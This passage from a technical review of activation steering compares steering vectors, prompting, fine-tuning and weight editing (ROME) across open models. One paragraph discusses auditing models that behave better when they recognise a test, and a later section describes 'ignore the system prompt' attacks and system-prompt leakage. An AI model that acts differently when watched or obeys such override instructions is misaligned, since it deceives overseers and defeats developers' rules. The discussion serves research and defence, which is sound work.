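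The effect of steering toward a trait such as friendliness could instead fade as the conversation moves on. In the earlier Gemma 2 9B result, steering only four tokens worked better in short prompts than in long ones, which suggests that distance can weaken control. Researchers should measure the intended effect separately at the beginning, middle and end of a reply, because one overall score could hide a loss near the end.

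### The same method in other models

A steering vector is made for one model, so a researcher who changes models normally has to make a new one. The method may not work equally well on the new model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering off Course* with up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Function vectors and task vectors both represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To make a function vector, the researcher averages the output of each selected attention head over prompts with ten worked examples, then sums these averages. Adding this vector to an activation should make the model perform the task without any examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt with none.

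The tests covered eleven tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capitals and translations. Da Silva and colleagues calculated recovery by dividing a model's accuracy with the vector by the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. A model that scores 72 per cent with the vector and 80 per cent with the examples therefore has a recovery of 90 per cent. The table gives the percentage of combinations of model and task that exceeded each recovery level.

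| Recovery | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| 75 per cent | 37 | 68 | 54 |
| 90 per cent | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| 100 per cent | 12 | 28 | 16 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the search for a 32-layer model tried 2,048 settings (8 numbers of heads, 8 strengths and 32 layers) and kept the best result on only 50 test words. The best layer differed widely between models and tasks. The function vector method also assumes that a few attention heads carry the information about the task, which was not always true. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

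The results were better in large models. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and training but found no clear pattern.

The study also tested DoLa, a method intended to make answers more factual by comparing the next-token probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier one. On a truthfulness benchmark, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 per cent. Of the other nine models, only Pythia improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44 to 39 per cent. DoLa does not set a variable, and function vectors and task vectors differ from DAS subspaces, concept directions and SAE features, so the study is indirect evidence about those last three. It is still a good reason not to assume that a method developed on one or two models will work on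 another.

Tan and colleagues found more agreement between their two models. Steering tended to work well on the same sets of questions in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the changed ones. For this kind of vector, the choice of behaviour may therefore matter more than the choice of model, though this is based on only two models.

### Frontier models and audits

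Except for the larger models in Da Silva and colleagues' study, all the models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Recent work at Anthropic studies Claude, a much more capable model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a small part of Claude's activity plays a special role in deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by comparing this activity to the thoughts that people can describe, control and reason with.

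The researchers find these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words by measuring how activations affect later outputs, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when an entry of the activation changes slightly. The averaging favours representations whose effect is similar across contexts, which reliable control requires. But steering often requires large changes, and their effects can differ from those of small ones.

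The interventions concern transfer between tasks. Once a representation of France is active, Claude can reportedly use it to name France's capital, currency or continent. Preventing Claude from using the whole set of these representations reportedly left ordinary conversation intact but impaired more demanding reasoning. This supports the claim that the set has a distinctive function, but reliably setting one concept on every input is a stricter requirement.

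A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a safety auditor could weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Suppose that weakening it would raise the rate of harmful behaviour by 30 percentage points, but the vector used to do this works in reverse on a third of the scenarios and lowers the rate there by 30 points. The average rise would be only 10 points, and the model would look safer than it is. The auditor therefore needs to check each scenario separately, as well as making the usual comparison with random vectors.

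### What distinguishes handles that transfer

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict whether a concept direction will work on held-out questions. The first is agreement between examples. Each training question gives a difference between the activations for the two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If three questions give (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average is (1/3, 0), which points the same way as the first two differences and opposite to the third. They measured agreement as the cosine between each question's difference and the steering vector. Sets with higher cosines had larger effects and fewer reversals.

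The second property is how well the direction separates the two groups of activations. The researchers rescaled positions along it so that the two groups had means of 1 and −1, and calculated the discriminability index

d′ = distance between the means / standard deviation within the groups

With a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. If the positions follow a normal distribution, about 2 per cent of the activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31 per cent fall on the wrong side. The two groups were clearly separated in the sets that steered best and overlapped in the sets that steered worst.

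*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes the failures to using a straight direction for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That is a plausible explanation of both correlations, but Tan and colleagues mention the possibility that what people regard as one behaviour is several behaviours for the model. Averaging their directions would also produce low agreement, even if each behaviour were linear. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by grouping questions with similar differences and making a vector for each group. If the model represents several linear behaviours, each vector should work well within its own group and on new questions of the same kind.

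The most successful transfers in these studies involved grammatical number, gender and output language. These variables have few values, and the correct one is usually clear from the text. The answer to a personality question can depend on many considerations, so one direction is less likely to suit every question. The comparison is not controlled, though, because the grammar studies also used donor sentences and searched for the best layer at each position, whereas the personality studies used one fixed layer per model. Testing DAS on the personality questions, or a fixed vector on number agreement, would show how much of the difference comes from the variable and how much from the method.

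Tan and colleagues give a mathematical reason why success on familiar inputs doesn't reliably predict success on distant ones. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a single direction can work on inputs close to the training examples even if the model's representation bends further away. The linear representation hypothesis implies that the same direction works everywhere. Testing this requires inputs at increasing distances from the training data, as in the comparison of languages, where transfer weakened as their syntax became less alike.

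## Comparing the control with prompting and fine-tuning

Even when steering works on new inputs, a study that compares it only with other vectors or with no intervention cannot show whether it improves on prompting or fine-tuning. AXBENCH (Wu et al., January 2025) compares steering with both on a large scale. Most later work on the question reuses its concepts and scoring, and often its published results.

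### The AXBENCH results

The concepts come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, whose features an automatic pipeline had described in words. Wu and colleagues drew 500 of these descriptions for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each method had to make the model include the requested concept when replying to ordinary requests, in at most 128 tokens. The supervised methods could learn from the 144 examples for that concept. The researchers also tuned the steering strength for each concept.

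For the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the instruction is placed before the user's request. The three fine-tuning baselines learned only from the half of the examples that express the concept. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and it took so much compute that it was run for only 20 concepts on the 2B model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 2,304 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 4 trains 18,432 numbers instead of 5.3 million. LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) leaves the weights unchanged and learns to rewrite a low-dimensional part of the activations at prompt tokens. AXBENCH counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it could equally count as steering because it alters activations and not weights.

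The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge's marks for concept, instruction following and fluency, so a reply can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5 per cent of replies scored above zero, because the lowest nonzero score is 1. An average of 0.894 means that at least 44.7 per cent scored above zero, because the highest score is 2.

The table gives these averages and two other measures. The win rate is the percentage of concepts on which a method scored higher than the SAE, with ties counting as half. Detection is the probability that a method gives a text with the concept a higher score than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

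| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, all sites | Win rate against SAE | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 94.5 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | 89.0 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | 0.676 | 88.8 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | 82.5 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 81.8 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 58.7 | 0.942 |
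| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 50.0 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 | 48.8 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 43.0 | 0.940 |

Prompting came first on average, but its lead depended on the model. On the 2B model, it was level with LoReFT and somewhat ahead of ReFT-r1. Larger models are better at following written requests, and prompting scored about 50 per cent higher on the 9B model. The scores of the other methods, which work on activations or weights, rose slightly or fell.

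The methods ranked differently on detection. Difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 did best, with no significant difference between them, and prompting a language model to judge the text came just behind. The probe was therefore among the best methods for detecting a concept, although it was among the worst for steering a model to produce it. Choosing the SAE feature that best separated the training examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A user who has labelled examples and only wants to monitor a model for a concept thus has good reason to use activations, even though a prompt is better for making the model write about it.

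### Training the vector better

AXBENCH compared particular ways of making a vector, and the poor results could have come from the training. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced reference-free preference steering, or RePS, which learns from pairs of replies to the same instruction. One reply, y_c, contains the concept and the other, y, is the model's ordinary reply. With the vector in place, training increases

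Δ = (β / length of y_c) log P(y_c) − (1 / length of y) log P(y)

by minimising −log σ(Δ). The weight β is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for the ordinary reply exceeds its log-probability for the steered one, with a minimum of 1. If these are −50 and −80, β is 30, and training concentrates on making the steered reply more likely. This is useful because a reply about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is something an ordinary model would almost never write.

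A second term trains the same vector to remove the concept. It subtracts the activation's component along w wherever that component is positive, and rewards the model for then preferring the ordinary reply. Training also used randomly drawn steering strengths, so that the vector would work over a range of them.

Bao and colleagues later tested their prompt-only vectors on the same benchmark. The next table gives both papers' overall scores at the earlier of the two layers for each Gemma 2 model. The Gemma 3 and Qwen tests used 100 concepts instead of 500.

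| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 | 1.060 |
| Vector, ordinary objective | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 | 0.798 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 | 0.947 |
| Prompt-only vector, preference objective | 0.803 | 0.905 | – | – | 1.102 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 | – |
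| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 | – |

Most of the improvement over AXBENCH came from changes in how the vectors were trained rather than from the new objective. In AXBENCH, a vector trained with the ordinary objective and a fixed strength averaged 0.026. With random strengths and a search over 72 training configurations, the same objective averaged 0.650 across the four Gemma 2 sites, and RePS raised this to 0.720. On Gemma 3, RePS added only 0.01 to 0.04. The very low original score was therefore due more to that training recipe than to the limits of a single vector.

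The better vectors also changed the comparison with fine-tuning. At the layers in the table, a single RePS vector scored higher than LoRA or LoReFT trained with the same objective on Gemma 2 9B and both Gemma 3 models, despite having far fewer trainable parameters. At the later layer of Gemma 2 9B, however, the vector scored 0.624, compared with 0.633 for LoRA and 0.759 for LoReFT. LoReFT did very badly on Gemma 3 27B, and the paper suggests that a longer search over training settings might have helped. The results show that a vector can be a good choice when examples are scarce, but with only 72 pairs of replies per concept, they don't show how fine-tuning would compare with more data.

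Prompting scored higher than steering on every model in the table except the smallest and the largest. On Qwen, Bao and colleagues measured 1.102 for their prompt-only vectors and 1.060 for prompting. They interpret the similar prompting scores on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen as a sign that prompting has stopped improving while steering continues to benefit from larger models. The much higher prompting scores on Gemma 3 make this doubtful, although those tests allowed replies of up to 768 tokens and used adjusted data, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. A lead of 0.042 across 100 concepts is also too small to establish that steering has overtaken prompting in larger models.

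### Steering from a written description

Making a new steering vector for each concept takes examples and training, whereas a prompt needs only a description. Several recent methods remove this disadvantage by training one network that turns any description into an intervention. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) used about 16,000 concepts from the AXBENCH collection to train such a hypernetwork to output steering vectors that help the steered model predict the wanted replies. Their best version simplifies HyperDAS's design and also takes as input the activations that the user's request produces.

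In May 2026, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single vector with a series of small movements. Their method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), learns a function v that gives a direction of movement for the current activation h, time t and concept description c. With N steps and a total time T, each step is

h_next = h + (T/N) v(h, t, c)

The output of v changes as the activation moves, so the path can bend and can differ between tokens. If v always returned the same vector, the steps would add up to ordinary steering with strength T. The main experiments used three steps and T = 2 for every concept, which avoids having to search for a strength.

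| Method | 2B, known concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, known concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer matched prompting on concepts it was trained on but not on new ones, which is a considerable limitation because prompting needed no training for either. FLAS scored higher than prompting in all four comparisons, and Jin and colleagues call it the first learned method to do so consistently.

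The claim is well supported for the 2B model, where the lead on new concepts is 0.253 and the 95 per cent confidence interval for FLAS runs from 0.968 to 1.060. For the 9B model, the lead is only 0.022. The prompting scores also came from earlier papers. *DIAL* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that HyperSteer and FLAS used different sets of new concepts, so the prompting and FLAS figures in the last column apparently come from different tests.

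*DIAL* compares FLAS with prompting directly, using the released FLAS network for Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. FLAS scored 0.997 on the benchmark's 500 concepts and 0.987 on the new ones, while prompting scored 1.049 and 1.060. This reverses the order Jin and colleagues reported for this model. The differences, about 0.05 and 0.07, are also small, so the safest reading is that FLAS roughly equals prompting on the 9B model.

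DIAL itself learns from the effect of a prompt. For each next token, the unsteered model gives one probability without the instruction and another with it, and training combines them as

P_α ∝ P_without^(1−α) × P_with^α

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 without the instruction, and the instruction changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The first token's probability is 0.67 with α = 0.5, 0.8 with α = 1 (the same as with the instruction), and 0.94 with α = 2. A small network learns to produce these probabilities by editing activations, without training on example replies. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also aims for steering that mimics prompting.

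At α = 2, DIAL scored 1.059 on the benchmark concepts and 1.036 on the new ones, about the same as prompting. Its clearer advantage is adjustable strength. As α rose from 0.5 to 2, the concept score rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42, whereas telling the model in words how strongly to follow an instruction did not give fine control. Steering may therefore be more useful than its overall score suggests for a user who wants only a hint of a style.

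The closer these methods come to matching prompting, however, the less they resemble setting one identified variable. Given only a concept's description, HyperSteer produced a fixed vector for each concept and scored 0.373 on new concepts with the 2B model. Letting the vector also depend on the user's request raised the score to 0.608. FLAS scored 0.837 with one step and 1.015 with three. Some of the improvement therefore comes from changing the activations differently for each input, which a concept direction by definition does not do. Good scores for these methods are evidence that activations are a workable place to intervene, but not that the model stores each concept along one line.

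### A defence of sparse autoencoders

In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AXBENCH underestimated SAEs because the automatic descriptions of their features were poor. They relabelled the features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. The labels come from people, because users add tags such as "baseball" to their own posts.

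The procedure treats each feature as a detector for a tag. If the feature is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, it predicts that the post has the tag. Suppose this is right for 40 of the 50 posts about baseball and wrong for 10 other posts. The ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is then

2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 10 + 10) = 0.8

Jørgensen and Hansen give false alarms extra weight. If 1 per cent of all posts have the tag, their setting counts each false alarm about ten times, which lowers the score in this example to about 0.42. They suspect that users often leave out a tag that would fit, so a feature can seem wrong just because the post mentions the subject in passing. The heavier penalty favours features with a high activity threshold, which respond to the main subject of a post.

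They then dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. To steer, they clamped the feature to one of 20 values between 100 and 575 and added back the reconstruction error. They generated 20 replies at each value and used repeated cross-validation, choosing the value on some of the replies and measuring the score on the rest.

For several forums, the steered models scored about as high as the LoRA baseline in AXBENCH (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31). These scores are far above the 0.191 and 0.140 that AXBENCH reported for SAE features at those layers. The result also held at layer 17, which the researchers had not used to tune their procedure. But LoRA was the weakest of the fine-tuning baselines. LoReFT had scored 0.777 and 0.764 on the same model, so the "simple baselines" of the title do not include the strongest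 one. Jørgensen and Hansen say their features still score below prompting.

The labels seem to matter. When the researchers used 100 random features with their original descriptions, the scores largely matched those in AXBENCH, so the new setup alone doesn't explain the gain. Using a separate strength for each feature doesn't explain it either, because the AXBENCH paper states that its researchers also chose the strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AXBENCH as using one strength throughout. Leaving out the filter for output scores made only a modest difference.

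Their test is also easier than AXBENCH, which starts with a requested concept and requires each method to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the features of an SAE and all the tags of a forum, and evaluate only the pairs that match best. If a forum has 1,000 common tags and good features exist for 50 of them, this procedure can give an excellent average even though a user who wants one of the other 950 has no good feature to use. The results show that some SAE features have reliable effects and that better labels can identify them, but they don't measure how often an SAE contains a feature for the concept a user wants.

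Simpler labels also raised the prompting score, presumably because "baseball" is easier to write about than many automatic descriptions, so part of the gain for SAE features may come from easier concepts. Easier concepts cannot explain all of it, because the gap between feature steering and prompting narrowed for the concept mark, the only one of the three marks that depends on the label. The larger gap in the overall score would then come mainly from replies that followed the instruction less well or were less fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

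### What the comparison measures

Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this can make the baseline seem unfair. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a method for a product, who has no reason to ignore the benefit of existing training. But if the question is whether a vector represents "baseball", a better result from prompting reveals little, because the prompt can draw on everything the model knows about carrying out a request, while the vector has to produce the whole effect from one layer.

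The choice of concepts also affects the ranking. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions in AXBENCH often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and they attribute at least part of the poor SAE result to this. A feature may detect a certain word well even though that word is a strange thing to ask a model to write about. Better descriptions would help every method that receives them, but wrong descriptions hurt the SAE baseline most because they lead the researcher to steer with the wrong feature. The other methods learn from examples that at least express the concept as described.

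*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompting and steering on targets at three levels of detail, covering personality, sentiment and language features in three models. Prompting worked about equally well at all three levels. Steering could match or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell behind at the two finer ones, by more at the finest. This would help explain the AXBENCH ranking, since many of its concepts are narrow. It also suggests that steering is more suitable for setting a general tone than for meeting a precise requirement.

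A language model judged almost all of these replies, and it makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that received a concept mark of 0 even though their subject was close to the label or matched it fully. One such error turns an overall score of 2 into 0. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give some marks more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another. Random errors would lower every score and matter little for large differences, such as the one between 0.165 and 0.894. They matter more for the comparison of FLAS with prompting on the 9B model, where two papers ranked them in opposite orders.

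The methods also differ in the access they require, which the scores don't measure. A steering vector requires access to the model's internal activations, as Sun and colleagues note for HyperSteer, whereas anyone who can send a model text can prompt it. The experiments here used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they cannot show how the methods would rank on the most capable current models. However, the results from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 3 27B give no sign that prompting loses its advantage as instruction following improves.

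### Suppressing a concept and resisting contrary prompts

Many uses of control require a model to leave something out. In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues tested this with requests that would normally bring out a concept. They compared applying the steering vector with a negative strength against using a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept. They changed the concept mark from s to 2 − s, so a reply without the concept received 2.

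Prompting was again better on every model. On Gemma 3 12B and 27B it scored 1.297 and 1.258, compared with 1.035 and 1.031 for the RePS vector. On Gemma 2, the gap was generally larger at the later of the two layers. A vector that adds a concept can also remove it to some extent, but asking the model to leave the concept out works better when no one is trying to counteract the request.

The ranking changed when the user's message tried to override the restriction. For this test, the researchers wrote 20 rules like those in system prompts, such as format requirements, and checked the content with a program instead of a language model. One attack told the model to ignore the system prompt. The table gives the suppression scores.

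| Defence | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, ordinary objective | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The prompt probably fails because a model that follows instructions well will also follow an instruction to disregard an earlier one. This attack was more effective on larger models. The vector acts on the activations whatever the user writes, so the user cannot tell the model to ignore it. However, at the later layer in each of the two Gemma 2 models, the RePS vector did no better than a system prompt placed before the user's message.

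A second attack filled the prompt with many example questions and answers that broke the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector was much more robust to this attack than a system prompt at the beginning, and about as robust as one placed after the user's message. Repeating the rule at the end therefore defends well against many examples but poorly against a direct instruction to ignore the rule. It also made the model more likely to reveal its system prompt.

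Bao and colleagues found the same weakness in prompting when it was used to introduce a concept that the user's request asked the model to leave out. Vectors trained with the preference objective and applied to the whole text at full strength resisted these requests best, but they badly damaged the models. With such vectors, Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy on a short set of arithmetic problems fell from 97 to 6.9 per cent. Lowering the strength to 80 or 50 per cent did not resolve this conflict between resistance and accuracy. Vectors applied only to the prompt were a better compromise, as they resisted the requests less but kept arithmetic accuracy at 79.2 per cent.

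A steering vector's resistance to user instructions is valuable to a developer whose rules should hold against users. It is less welcome to a user who wants to correct the model's behaviour during a conversation, because the vector keeps acting after the user asks the model to stop. A comparison of prompting and steering therefore has to specify whose instructions should prevail.

### Long prompts and lost abilities

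Bao and colleagues also compared their vectors with prompting on the same arithmetic problems, whose prompts are about 1,000 tokens long. The table gives the overall steering score, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets. The vectors here were trained with the ordinary objective.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – (79.0) | – (93.0) | – (97.0) |
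| Prompting | 1.03 (61.0) | 1.33 (88.6) | 1.47 (93.4) |
| Vector on the whole text | 0.66 (10.7) | 0.64 (8.6) | 0.75 (6.6) |
| Prompt-only vector | 0.36 (50.5) | 0.49 (68.4) | 1.04 (78.2) |

Prompting was best on both measures in all three models, including Qwen, where prompt-only vectors had been slightly ahead on the short AXBENCH requests. A method chosen using short prompts could therefore be the wrong one for longer prompts. Even with prompting, asking Gemma 2 2B to bring in an unrelated concept lowered its accuracy by 18 points, so some of the damage in any steering experiment comes from the odd task itself. On Qwen, prompting lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, while applying the vector to the whole text lowered it by about 90.

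Steering may compare better with prompting in conversations with many turns. An instruction given only once tends to lose its effect as the conversation grows, whereas a method that acts on every token applies the same influence throughout. *DIAL* reports promising examples of this, although its training used only single-turn replies.

### Using steering and prompting together

A user can combine these methods. On the new AXBENCH concepts, DIAL and an ordinary prompt together scored 1.218 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.060 for the prompt alone. The combination is useful when a prompt changes the model's output in the intended way, but too weakly.

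*DIAL* also compares steering with prompting on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a reply in a certain format. A reply succeeds only if it meets all of its prompt's requirements. Across six models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters, prompting alone succeeded on 53.4 to 83.4 per cent of prompts. Steering alone, at the best of four strengths for each model, succeeded on 42.3 to 57.1 per cent. Adding steering at α = 1 to the written instruction raised the score by 2.0 to 11.7 points on five models and lowered it by 0.4 on Qwen 2.5 7B. These results may somewhat favour DIAL, because its training included all 25 types of IFEval instruction and 376 of the requests, though not the matching instruction texts.

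The gain does not depend on changing activations. With each method at its best strength, directly combining the model's two sets of next-token probabilities, as in the formula that trains DIAL, came within two points of the combined method on five of the six models and did better on the sixth. The practical argument for intervening inside the model in this case is speed. Combining probabilities requires running the model twice for every token, which in one serving system reduced throughput to 41 to 86 per cent of normal, while DIAL kept 96 to 99 per cent.

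## Making the change permanent: editing weights and training

Anyone running a steered model has to apply the intervention every time and can choose to leave it out. A developer who wants to release a model without specific knowledge therefore needs to change the weights permanently. Storing a steering vector in a layer's bias would do this, but it would shift the activations in the same direction for every input. More selective methods write a new value into the weights that seem to store the variable, remove the variable's direction from the weights, or train the model under a constraint that discourages it from using the variable.

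### Writing a new fact into one layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT models store facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the first vectors of the subject's name, and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
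3. In the third run, the noise stays but the researcher restores one activation to its clean value.

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.31 after the restoration, the activation has an effect of 0.30. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of a feed-forward block recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for an attention block. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve information about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

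Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), puts this to the test. It treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value, which holds the properties recalled. The key is an average over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. Gradient descent then finds a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

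W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how keys normally vary, and it keeps the change small along directions that many other keys share. Suppose W turns the key (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the key (0, 1) into (0, 3), and the new value for (1, 0) should be (5, 1). Without C, the edit adds (3, 1) times the first entry of any incoming key to the output. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 3), but the output for a partly similar key such as (0.2, 1) changes by (0.6, 0.2). An edit can therefore affect other subjects, and the effect grows as their keys become more similar to the edited one.

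On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so 99.6 per cent of the time, so this test hardly distinguishes the two methods. On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and left other subjects unchanged, while each earlier method failed to do one or the other. They took this as confirmation that middle feed-forward blocks store facts.

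### Whether the location predicts where editing works

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layer where the tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the layers, then edited it with ROME at nine different layers in turn. They scored each edit by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

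rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

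These figures slightly overstate the case, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, reinforcing them, and editing with MEMIT or with fine-tuning restricted to one or five layers. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an artificial task in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise used in tracing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and scores based on paraphrases.

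Their explanation is that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, and a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing measures where information passes in normal operation, not where an edit would be sufficient to change a fact. Someone who only wants to change a fact should therefore try several layers and compare the results. Tracing still helped ROME somewhat by pointing to the last token of the subject's name, since edits optimised for that token work better on average than those optimised for other tokens.

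### Whether a successful edit supports the location

Many studies also make the reverse inference. They edit a suspected location, see the behaviour change as expected, and conclude that the location was right. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case in which this evidence looks excellent but the conclusion is wrong.

Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method for making Alpaca 7B more truthful. It trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds to each head's output the mean difference between its activations on true and false answers. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of heads, and the selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This doesn't establish that the selected heads are better places to intervene, although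 it would by the usual standard. The probe and the vector come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor vector, even if some other vector would work well there.

To compare the locations fairly, they looked for the best possible edit at each one. They trained a small weight change that amounts to adding

(a·o) W b

to the residual stream, where o is the combined output of a layer's heads and W is the matrix that writes it to the stream. The trained vector a sets the strength for each input, and b is nonzero only for the heads under test. Training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones. With the 16 selected heads, the result was about as good as training without any restriction on heads. With 16 random heads, it was often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of these were also as effective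 as the unrestricted training. None of the five had an accurate probe.

A successful edit is weak evidence that it was made at the right location if edits at wrong locations succeed almost as often. For example, if a trained edit works 95 per cent of the time at the right location and 90 per cent of the time at a wrong one, a success raises the probability of having the right location from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

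Success at random heads doesn't show that the selected heads have no special role, because an optimised edit can create truthful behaviour by a route the model never normally uses. But the same doubt applies to every location for which the evidence comes from an optimised intervention, including the subspaces that DAS learns.

A defender could also say that the model stores truthfulness in many heads, each of which is a genuine location. This may be so, but the claim would then lose most of its usefulness, because nobody could monitor a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads if changing entirely different heads can alter it. Wang and Veitch see no useful sense in which a behavior is localized if the chosen location works no better than a random one. They report that the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so these heads may have more to do with how the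 model ranks given answers than with what it writes.

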